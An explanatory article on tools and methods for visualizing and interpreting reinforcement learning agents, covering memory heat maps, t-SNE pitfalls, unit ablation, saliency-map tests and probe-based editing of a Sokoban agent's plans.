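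The paper attributes the highest values to the safety of this position and the points for the upper bricks. If training counted every reward as 1, as in the original deep Q-network, the extra points could not have contributed, and the rapid series of hits would be the better explanation.

Clicking on a point opens two images. One uses guided backpropagation, as DQNViz does, to mark influential pixels. The other draws a box around the part of the screen that feeds the most active unit of the third convolutional layer. The box usually contained the ball. With the standard filter sizes of 8, 4 and 3 pixels and steps of 4, 2 and 1, its width is

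$$1 + 7 + 3 \times 4 + 2 \times 8 = 36 \text{ pixels}.$$

A 36-by-36-pixel box covers 18% of the image, so it can contain the ball even if the unit isn't responding to the ball. In one Pong state, the ball was outside the box and the agent failed to hit it. Seng and colleagues treat the box's failure to cover the ball as the cause of the agent's miss, but a single example cannot establish that.

The other two views use data from test games. A timeline shows the agent's actions and marks the random ones. In one stretch of Breakout, the agent repeated the same sequence of actions four times until a random move ended the loop. The experiments with DQNViz showed similar behavior.

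### Why a large gap is not confidence

The last view converts the Q-values of each step into numbers that add up to one, using the softmax function:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b}}.$$

Each line represents one step and crosses one axis per action, and its colour shows how much the Q-values vary between actions. Seng and colleagues interpret high variance as a sign that the agent is aware of which action to perform. Groß and colleagues similarly interpret Q-values as confidence in an action.

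A gap between two Q-values measures a predicted difference in reward, so its size depends on the units of reward. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, softmax gives 73% and 27%. Multiplying every reward in the game by ten changes neither the best strategy nor the evidence for it, but the Q-values become 20 and 10, and softmax now gives the first action more than 99.99%. A calibrated confidence of 73% would mean that the action is the best in 73% of such cases. To test this, someone would have to try every action in many states, play on from each, and count how often the top-ranked action did best.

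A small gap does not necessarily mean that the agent was uncertain either. In Pong, the lines were nearly flat when the ball was far from the paddle, because almost any move would do. In Breakout, one line had a high value for "stay" after the paddle had missed the ball. No move could save the ball by then, so the gap cannot mean that the agent had learned how to avoid losing it.

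## Agents with recurrent memory

The Q-networks in DQNViz choose each move from the last four screens. This works in Breakout, because each screen shows the whole playing field and four of them show where the ball is heading. It fails in partially observable tasks, where the agent needs information that has left its view. For example, an agent that walks past a key and later reaches a locked door cannot connect the two if it sees only the last four screens.

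A recurrent layer helps because its hidden state can carry information from earlier steps. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced the first fully connected layer of a deep Q-network with an LSTM of 512 units and gave the network one frame at a time. A single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the LSTM has to combine each frame with information from earlier frames.

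They made the task harder by blanking each screen with probability one half. A network needs at least two visible frames to determine the ball's direction. With four frames of input, fewer than two are visible in 5 of 16 cases, and with ten, in only about 1%. Even so, a ten-frame network without memory struggled to score above zero, while the recurrent one regularly scored more than 10 out of 21. On a wider set of games, neither design had a systematic advantage.

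This recurrent agent still learns Q-values. Many later agents with memory do not, and the tools for them therefore display action probabilities instead.

### A heat map of an agent's memory

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) is a visual analytics system for agents that navigate a three-dimensional world. The agent's network outputs a probability for each of eight movements. Training with the advantage actor-critic algorithm (A2C) raises the probability of movements that turn out better than the network's estimate of the situation. After training, the agent always takes the most probable movement. The network updates its memory, a GRU with 512 units, from each new image.

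The agent plays a scenario in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent loses 8 points of health every 8 steps, gains 20 for each health pack (up to a maximum of 100) and loses 30 for each poison vial. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 525 steps. At full health, an agent that found nothing would last about 100 steps. The agent sees only a 90-degree field ahead, and its input does not include its health.

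DRLViz draws the memory as a heat map with one row per unit and one column per step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange and values near zero are grey. LSTMVis had dropped heat maps because the order of the rows is arbitrary. DRLViz lets the user sort the rows, over the whole episode or a selected interval. The main criteria are a unit's total activity, its total change from step to step, its stability (the inverse of change), and the difference between its average inside the interval and outside it.

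Four invented units show how much the choice matters. Suppose an episode has six steps and the user selects the last three to calculate the difference:

| Unit | Values | Activity | Change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

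Unit 3 looks most like a memory of something that happened at step 4, but only the last criterion ranks it first. Jaunet and colleagues describe the most active units as those most involved in decisions. Unit 1 is the most active here, but its value is constant, so it cannot explain why the agent turns left at one moment and right at another. Sorting by stability over the whole episode ties unit 1 with unit 4, which stores nothing.

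Other views show the agent's path on a map, the image it sees with a saliency map, the action probabilities and a t-SNE projection of the hidden states. Selecting part of the path filters the heat map to those steps. The user can also drag a timeline over the heat map, such as one that marks when a health pack is in view, and look for rows that change with it. The simulator supplies the data for these timelines, so a different environment needs its own. According to Jaunet and colleagues' code page, each recorded episode must include the hidden states and, at every step, the agent's position, orientation and health and the objects in view.

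One DRLViz timeline shows the ambiguity of each decision, which the tool calculates as one minus the variance of the action probabilities. The paper gives the range of this measure as 0 to 1. With eight actions, however, the variance is at most about 0.11, when one action has a probability of 1. Unless the program rescales the result, a completely certain agent still has an ambiguity of about 0.89.

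### From a fatal mistake back to the memory

Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 episodes and found that fewer than 50 of the 512 units were highly active throughout an episode. Some units were active when a health pack was in view and inactive otherwise. In one five-step interval, these units stayed inactive although a pack was visible, and the saliency map did not highlight the pack either. The researchers suggest that the agent had not perceived it.

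In the most detailed case, the timeline of events showed two episodes in which the agent died after picking up poison. In one, it had picked up three vials, although the video showed that it had room to avoid them. The saliency map highlighted the vials, so the network had probably detected them.

The user selected the interval with the three vials and sorted the units by difference. The top unit was light orange for most of the episode, turned blue when the agent picked up poison, and then gradually returned to orange. Jaunet and colleagues interpret this unit as the agent's record of its own health, which the agent learned to keep without ever receiving the health value.

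At the second-to-last vial, the unit stayed orange even though the agent's health was below 20. The video showed that the agent had tried to avoid this vial and touched it only after it was out of view. About 20 steps later, the agent picked up another vial together with a health pack and died. The proposed explanation is that the memory had not registered the earlier vial, so the agent acted as if it had enough health to take both.

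Other explanations also fit the sequence. The gradual return to orange could reflect health packs that the agent collected afterwards. The unit could also just record recent contact with poison, in which case it would give the agent no estimate of its health. The agent might also have steered towards the pack regardless of the poison. Setting the unit to its blue value after the missed vial and letting the agent play on would help decide between these explanations.

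A second task depends more heavily on memory. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order, and any other order ends the episode. The walls and items move between episodes. This agent has only 128 units. Two of them changed around the time the agent collected the health pack and kept their new values until the end, which suggests that they record progress through the list. The saliency map did not highlight the sphere until the agent had collected the other three items.

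The agent also went into the same dead end twice and turned right for almost 15 steps to get out. An expert who examined the episode concluded that the agent's memory did not contain the dead end. The agent's return is weak evidence for this, because the network could have stored the location without learning to use it.

Checking several episodes also helped an expert interpret one of this agent's units. In the first episode, the unit was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, so he took it as a sign that the agent had seen the green armour. He revised this after viewing further episodes, where the unit was grey if no armour was in view at the start. He eventually linked it to seeing any armour and to having collected the green armour.

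### Playing with most of the memory removed

DRLViz is also meant to help users find a small set of units that can replace the whole memory. Jaunet and colleagues tested this by multiplying the hidden state by a mask of ones and zeros before each decision. They ran 100 episodes with each of three masks:

| Units kept | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
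| All 512 | 504.0 | 37.6 | 4.3 | 81.5 |
| The 256 most active | 493.9 | 37.9 | 4.7 | 81.6 |
| 12 chosen with DRLViz | 462.3 | 34.4 | 4.9 | 78.0 |

The agent performed nearly as well with half of its memory units. With 12 units, it survived 8% fewer steps and sometimes ran in circles or into walls. That is a small loss for removing 98% of the memory. However, the table has no row for 12 random units or the 12 most active ones, so it is unclear how much the selection in DRLViz contributed.

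The result also depends on where the mask acts. If it affects only the decision, the other 500 units continue to update and can pass information to the 12 that remain. If the network also carries the masked state to the next step, the 12 units are the whole memory. The description mentions only the mask's effect on the decision.

The ambiguity of the agent's decisions was constantly high with 12 units, which Jaunet and colleagues interpret as hesitation. The high ambiguity may partly be a result of the arithmetic, because each action's score is a weighted sum of the units, and removing most of them tends to bring the scores closer together. As with the Q-values above, softmax then gives more even probabilities, even if the agent still chooses the same action.

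### Changing the input

DRLIVE (Wang et al., 2021) helps users analyze recurrent agents that play Atari games. It summarizes long episodes visually, sorts the hidden and cell states by several metrics to bring interpretable units to the top, and lets the user change the agent's input to see what those units respond to.

Changing the input can help distinguish between explanations of a unit's behavior when a heat map cannot. In Pong, the paddle usually follows the ball, so a unit that responds to one will appear to respond to both. The user could erase the ball from a recorded frame and run the network again. If the unit's value changes, the ball's pixels affect it. If not, the unit may still be storing the ball's position from earlier frames, so the user would have to erase the ball from several successive frames to see how long the value lasts.

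Hausknecht and Stone had already done this type of experiment on their Pong agent. They recorded its LSTM activations while it played ten games with flickering screens, then replayed those games through the same network with every screen visible. Because both runs followed the recorded moves, any difference in activations came from the hidden screens. If the agent had been free to choose new moves, later screens would have differed too.

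For steps at which the last $i$ screens were hidden, they averaged the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert h^S_t - h^O_t \rVert^2}{\lVert h^O_t - h^O_{t-i} \rVert^2},$$

where $h^O_t$ is the state with hidden screens, $h^S_t$ is the state at the same moment with all screens visible, and $h^O_{t-i}$ is the state at the last visible screen. Suppose a single unit was at 0 when the screen went blank and would have reached 1 with a full view. If it reaches 0.6 without one, the ratio is 0.4²/0.6² = 0.44. If it moves to −0.6, the ratio is 7.1. A low ratio means that the memory keeps changing roughly as it would if the agent could still see.

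The recurrent network had a lower ratio than the ten-frame network for every number of hidden screens. Its states were about as far from the fully informed states as from the states at the last visible screen. In the one-unit example, this would mean getting halfway, so the memory only partly tracked the hidden game. Individual LSTM units were also most active at recognizable events, such as a missed ball or a bounce off the wall.

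### Where episodes diverge

DRLViz and DRLIVE both require a recurrent network, and some tools are also tied to one task. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020), for example, examines LSTM-based policies for a robot that tilts a maze to guide a ball through it. Robot control policies often learn in simulation and may then fail in the real world. *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) is designed to work with any agent and environment, with or without recurrent memory. The experts interviewed for the project expected little benefit from reading individual activations, so VISITOR shows how similar the internal states are instead of their values.

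The program uses UMAP to place the states from all episodes and agents on one shared map and connects the states of each episode with a line. A time-aware clustering algorithm produces candidate groups of states, which the user can label. At a low zoom level, the map shows only the density of the points, and images of individual states appear as the user zooms in.

Another layer shows where episodes diverge. The program merges states within a set distance of each other, bundles the lines between them and draws a line wider if more episodes follow it. Suppose one episode passes through states A, B and C and another through A′, B′ and D. If A merges with A′ and B with B′, the two lines run together and split after B. The program colours B because the number of connections changes there.

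Such a split can have several causes. If two agents act differently on the same screen, their policies differ at that point. If both episodes come from one agent, the game may have changed by chance, or the merged screens may have differed in a detail such as the ball's exact position. A recurrent agent can also act differently on identical screens because its hidden states differ. For example, the agent that collects four items in order should treat the blue sphere differently before and after it has the other three.

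VISITOR has a layer that can help with this last case by placing the map of observations beside a map of the network's activations and linking each state to its counterpart. The network distinguishes similar screens that lie far apart on the activation map, but may not have learned to tell apart different screens that lie together. The projection itself can also create or hide these distances.

The fourth layer maps changes instead of states. Each point combines the difference between two successive states with the action the agent took. A step to the right from (2, 3) to (3, 3) and another from (7, 8) to (8, 8) both change the position by (1, 0), so their points appear together even though the steps occur in different places.

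A reward curve below the map lets users jump to interesting moments. In Breakout, experts examined an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns action probabilities and limits how much each update can change them. They used the reward curve to find the moment when the ball broke through the wall, then located that moment on the map. The same view can plot the agent's value prediction against the reward it went on to collect. Metz and colleagues call the collected reward the true value, but it is comparable to the prediction only if the program discounts it the same way as in training.

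To compare agents, the user can select their episodes on the shared map and consult a list with a small bar chart of each model's average reward, episode length and other measures. Metz and colleagues used the game Seaquest to compare stages of training and Ms. Pac-Man to compare two agents with different training settings.

### Using the display to train an agent

The systems so far display agents that somebody else has trained. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a display to collect the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person usually watches two short behaviours at a time and chooses the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign each behaviour a score that agrees with these choices, and the agent then trains to earn a high score. A common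 formula for the probability that a person prefers behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two scores.

Kompatscher and colleagues let users compare whole groups of behaviours. Their program measures the similarity of movements by dynamic time warping, arranges them in a tree of clusters and draws the tree as rings. Clicking on a segment selects all the behaviours below it and shows their videos in a second view. There, users can remove outliers or move videos between groups. Lines inside the rings mark earlier comparisons and suggested new ones. In ten test cases, clusters from this tree contained behaviours with more similar rewards than clusters made from a t-SNE or PCA projection.

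To suggest groups, the program trains three reward models and looks for comparisons on which their predictions disagree. The score of two groups is

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{inter}}}{r\, v_{\text{intra}} + \epsilon},$$

where $v_{\text{inter}}$ measures disagreement between the groups, $v_{\text{intra}}$ disagreement within them, $r$ is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $v_{\text{inter}} = 0.6$ and $v_{\text{intra}} = 0.2$, two groups of four score 3, while groups of eight and two score only 0.75.

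A choice between groups of $m$ and $n$ behaviours produces $\max(m, n)$ pairs of training data, so groups of five and three produce five pairs. An earlier system used every possible pair, fifteen in this example, but Kompatscher and colleagues found that this often left the agent stuck with a mediocre strategy.

A cluster that mixes good and bad behaviour may mislead a VISITOR user without changing the agent, but in this system the mixture enters the training data. Suppose the preferred group contains behaviours worth 9, 8 and 2, and the other group contains 5, 4 and 3. The first group is better on average, but a pair that matches the 2 with the 3 trains the reward model on the wrong order, even though the person never judged that pair separately. The display also hides the reward model's predicted scores because seeing them could influence the person's choice. A tool for inspecting a finished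 model would normally show them.

The researchers used the system to teach simulated robots movements that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences collected in 34 minutes, and a two-legged one learned the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes.

They also tested the method with simulated raters on six tasks, with five training runs per method and task. Agents trained through interactive group comparison earned on average 69% more normalized reward than those trained on pairs. Group comparison based only on the program's suggestions was 41% better than pairs, but neither this difference nor the one between the two group methods was statistically significant. The number of preferences alone does not explain the results, since the interactive rater gave 690 on average and the one that followed suggestions gave 1,209. However, the interactive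 rater chose its groups by their true average rewards. A person has to judge these from videos, so the 69% does not measure what human users would achieve.

### Stored values, behaviour and responses

The four systems answer different questions because they record different things:

| System | Agents in the examples | Stored values | Behaviour | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRLViz | A2C with a GRU | Every unit at every step | Path, view and actions | Performance with units masked |
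| DRLIVE | Recurrent Atari agents | Hidden and cell states, sorted by metrics | Episode summaries | Responses to altered inputs |
| VISITOR | PPO in Breakout | Similarity of activations | Episodes on a shared map | None from altered inputs or units |
| Groupwise comparison | Simulated robots | None | Videos grouped by similarity | Later behaviour after training on the user's choices |

For the agent that died from poison, a map of behaviour could show that it approached this vial differently from other vials. The heat map also shows that one unit did not react to the vial. Altering the recorded images to keep the vial in view would test whether the unit failed to react because the vial disappeared, and changing the unit would test whether the missing reaction led to the agent's death.

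## Checking whether a visible pattern is real and affects the output

A cluster on a t-SNE map of an agent's states may be an artifact of the projection. Comparing the map with the original vectors can show whether the states really form a group. Even if they do, the agent's moves may not depend on what those states have in common. Testing that requires changing the network or its input and measuring the effect on the output.

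### How t-SNE places points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, first turns the distances between vectors into probabilities of being neighbours. Seen from vector $x_i$, the probability for $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts each point's width to match it, so the width is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.

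For each pair, the program averages the probabilities in both directions and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives $p_{ij}$. Pairs of points in the drawing have probabilities too:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2\right)^{-1}},$$

where $y_i$ is the position of point $i$ on the screen. From an initial arrangement, often a random one, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch

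$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The mismatch weights each pair by $p_{ij}$, so it rises steeply when the drawing separates close neighbours but only slightly when it puts unrelated points side by side.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 3,000 steps and a perplexity of 30 as typical settings for game-playing agents. These settings apply after reducing the data to 50 components, as Zahavy and colleagues did.

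### Why sizes, distances and clusters can mislead

Suppose two groups of vectors have the same shape, but the distances in one are ten times as large as in the other. t-SNE also makes the widths in the larger group ten times as large, so a distance of 30 with a width of 20 has the same weight as a distance of 3 with a width of 2, which is exp(−9/8), or about 0.32. If the groups are far apart, their internal probabilities are identical, and t-SNE draws both at about the same size. A tight cluster on the screen therefore may not contain unusually similar states.

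The gaps between clusters are no more reliable. With a width of 2, a vector at a distance of 40 has a weight of about 10⁻⁸⁷, and one at a distance of 400 has an even smaller weight. Because both weights are effectively zero, the mismatch is almost the same whichever vector is drawn closer, so the vectors' positions in the drawing depend largely on the initial arrangement.

t-SNE can also produce clusters from random data. Take 1,001 vectors with 512 components, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The distance between two of these vectors is about 32 on average, and the nearest of the 1,000 others is typically at about 29. No vector has neighbours in any useful sense. But with a perplexity of 2, the program has to give every point about two neighbours, however small their advantage over the rest. It then pulls these chance neighbours together, and the drawing fills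 with small clumps.

Successive states in recordings of play are nearly identical, so with a perplexity of 30, a state's neighbours may be little more than the 15 steps before it and the 15 after it. A cluster that looks like a situation the agent meets repeatedly can therefore be one stretch of one game. Counting how many episodes contribute to the cluster will show whether this has happened.

### Comparing the drawing with the data

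The easiest check is to run t-SNE again from a different random starting arrangement. A group that breaks up in the second plot is unreliable, but surviving groups may still be artifacts because every run uses the same probabilities and can repeat the same distortion. Some programs also start every run from the same arrangement, such as a principal component projection, which makes the results agree. Changing the perplexity is a stricter test because it changes the probabilities. Clumps in random data usually dissolve as the perplexity rises from 2 to 30 or 50, while well-separated groups with more members than the perplexity value remain.

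A neighbour-preservation score compares the drawing with the original vectors directly. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ vectors nearest to $i$ in the data, and $M_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest points on the screen, the score is

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap M_k(i)|}{k}.$$

If a state's five nearest vectors are A, B, C, D and E, and its five nearest points on the map are A, B, C, F and G, it scores 0.6. In a map of 120,000 states, the number Zahavy and colleagues used, a random arrangement would score only 0.00025 for $k = 30$. A score of 0.3 would be far above chance, but 70% of the neighbours on the screen would still be wrong. The average can also hide a badly distorted region, so it helps to colour each point by its own score. A high score is evidence that the map preserves neighbourhoods, but not that it preserves distances between clusters.

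To check whether clusters on a t-SNE map are real, the user has to return to the original vectors, for example by comparing the average distance within a cluster with the average distance to another one. This comparison is biased if the user picked the clusters from the map, because t-SNE tends to place close vectors together even in random data, so distances within any cluster will tend to be smaller than distances between clusters. One remedy is to create a baseline by shuffling each unit's values among the states, which preserves each unit's range of values but removes the relations between units. If the shuffled data produce clusters that are just as distinct, the original clusters are weak evidence of structure.

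The Atari model zoo contains a way to check a t-SNE map without relying on t-SNE. Its researchers mapped states from several Seaquest agents, using the 1,024 bits of the game console's memory instead of any network's activations. Agents trained by A2C and by an evolutionary method covered similar regions, while those trained by Ape-X, a variant of Q-learning, were elsewhere. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from a single screen which algorithm had produced it. In Seaquest, the classifier most often confused A2C and two evolutionary methods with one another, and videos of these agents showed the same weak strategy. This agreement makes it unlikely that the overlap on the map is a distortion.

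In animations of an Ape-X agent's network activity, one neuron appeared to detect submarines. The same researchers checked this by searching for the image patches that activated the neuron most strongly, and those patches showed submarines. Both displays indicate that submarines activate the neuron, but neither shows whether the agent would play differently without it.

### Disabling a unit

To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers usually hold the unit at a fixed value, often zero, and measure how much the output changes. Jaunet and colleagues did this to hundreds of units at once by applying masks to DRLViz's agent. The test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

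It can make an irrelevant unit look important by creating values that the network never meets. Suppose two units contribute $10(u_1 - u_2)$ to the score of an action, and the units are equal on every real input. Their contribution is always zero, so they have no influence on the agent's play. If their average value is 0.5, several interventions on an input where both are at 0.8 have these results:

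| Intervention | First unit | Second unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Set the first unit to zero | 0 | 0.8 | −8 |
| Set the first unit to its average | 0.5 | 0.8 | −3 |
| Copy the first unit from another input | 0.3 | 0.8 | −5 |
| Copy both units from another input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Zero, the average and the copied value are all ordinary values for the first unit, but they never occur in combination with the second unit's value. Copying both units' values gives a combination that does occur, but the experimenter has to know that the two units belong together.

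The opposite error occurs when the network stores the same information twice. If either of two units is enough to produce the right output, disabling just one has no effect. Only disabling both shows that the network needs the information.

Two comparisons help with these problems. The first is to disable the same number of randomly chosen units, which shows how much damage any such change would do. The second is to check whether the damage is specific, because a network that has merely received strange values should get worse at many things.

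### Two units that carry singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a network much like the one Strobelt and colleagues displayed in LSTMVis. It had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers wanted to know how it chooses between "greets" and "greet" in a sentence such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy", where the verb has to agree with "boy" although "cars" is closer.

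They generated sentences from fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. The network passed a sentence if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Unit 776 and unit 988 stood out:

| Example | All units active | Unit 988 disabled | Unit 776 disabled |
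|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | small loss |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | small loss | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 54.0% | small loss |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | small loss | 63.7% |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 82.0% | small loss |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | small loss | 79.2% |

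A loss of less than 10% counts as small. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. General damage to the network would not produce this pattern, and removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy on the difficult sentences to around chance. Lakretz and colleagues replicated the main findings in networks with other random starts and settings.

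Disabling the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3% on a mixed set of sentences from real text, but disabling the singular unit had no comparable effect, so testing on that set alone would not have identified the singular unit.

In short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", disabling any single unit had little effect on accuracy. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units that act as a backup in these sentences by encoding whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, whatever its role. Disabling all ten together reduced accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than disabling random sets of ten. When "cars" comes between "boy" and its verb, the ten units carry the same information as the singular unit until "cars", where they switch to plural and the singular unit does not.

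The researchers also investigated what protects the stored number from being overwritten. They trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure from the hidden state, and examined the units with the largest weights. Unit 1150 was active from the subject to the verb, even when another clause came between them, and dropped sharply afterwards. It had exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative ones to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, the number units therefore tend to keep their contents and ignore new input. Disabling the whole group of such syntax units hurt performance more than disabling random groups of the same size. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five tests with an intervening noun and just short of significance in the other.

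LSTMVis could have displayed all of these values, but a user might easily have missed the number units because both store their information as negative values, which count as off at any positive threshold. Even a line chart of the right units would not have shown their effect on the output. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two number units almost always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, possibly because the short-range units interfered. A user who read only the number units would have predicted the right verb in those cases.

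### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

Saliency maps already involve a kind of perturbation, since they measure how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that these changes are the wrong kind for explaining behaviour. Blurring part of a Breakout screen produces an image that the game could never show, so the network's response to it may mean little. A change in pixels also may not correspond to a change in something a person would name, such as the position of a tunnel.

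Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One of the three concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorized its route. The researchers who made the claim placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without collecting it. By contrast, Zahavy and colleagues claimed that their Seaquest agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this false.

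"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tested explanations using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state and then draws a normal screen from it. The agents were trained with A2C on Breakout and Amidar, a game where the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The paper used three types of saliency map, none of which was the guided backpropagation used in DQNViz.

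In Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted the gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognize a partial tunnel and aim at it. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's saliency therefore depended on its position, which rules out a general response to tunnels. The agent could still be aiming at tunnels in one part of the screen, but the experiment did not test this because it measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball.

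In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. The researchers altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent earned less in all four cases, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. With maps based on masking whole objects, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. All but one are described as insignificant in the paper's text, but three of the four are significant according to the p-values in its appendix.

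This result partly supports the maps, because the agent did play worse with a false score, as expected if the score mattered. However, the maps did not show how much a particular change would matter. The objection about unfamiliar values also applies here, since an agent that has never seen a score of 3,000 may fail for that reason alone.

In Amidar, nearby enemies appeared to be more salient, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the object-based maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. In maps based on blurring, saliency rose slightly as enemies got closer, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, this relation mostly disappeared, and only one of the five enemies still showed a statistically significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13.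 The relation in the recorded frames may have come from something else that changes as enemies approach.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They tested three hypotheses on agents without memory, and warn that repeated edits would work less well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier edits. The same problem applies to DRLIVE's altered inputs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, cite Atrey and colleagues' criticism as their reason for avoiding saliency maps, which they say can depend on subjective interpretation.

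### Editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has three convolutional LSTM layers, so each square of the board has its own 32 numbers in every layer. It updates these layers three times before each move. Nothing in its design makes it plan, but it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move, and the researchers wanted to know why.

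They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the 32 numbers for one square to predict what will happen there. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, or that it would never move there. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed course after running into an obstacle.

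The probes themselves might have computed the routes that the arrows show, using the positions of the boxes and walls. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board instead of the agent's memory. These did far worse, so the memory contains information that a linear probe cannot easily derive from the board.

It was still possible that the agent stored the routes without using them. The researchers therefore edited the memory. If $w_k$ is the vector that a probe uses to recognize class $k$, such as "right" or "never", and $g_{x,y}$ holds the 32 numbers for a square, the edit is

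$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, although each set consisted of 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions. For comparison, the researchers added random vectors of similar length:

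| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important control because almost any disturbance sent the agent the long way round in about a third of the levels, which makes a success rate of 56% less impressive. The random results also varied widely from one set of vectors to another. The evidence is strongest in the third layer, where the probe vectors redirected a box in 80.6% of the levels and random ones in only 4.1%. After successful edits, the arrows in the researchers' examples also showed the long route, which suggests that the agent had formed a different plan rather than just happening to make different moves.

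In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another agent with the same design and found that they did not need probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers taken across all squares, and identified 59 that represent future paths. A typical one is active on the squares where a box will later move right.

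To test these labels, they erased only a channel's value from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the current screen and the other channels. The channel lost what it had stored over time but, unlike a channel held at zero, still took fairly normal values. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

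They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and compared the results with edits based on probes:

| What was edited | Share of successful edits |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
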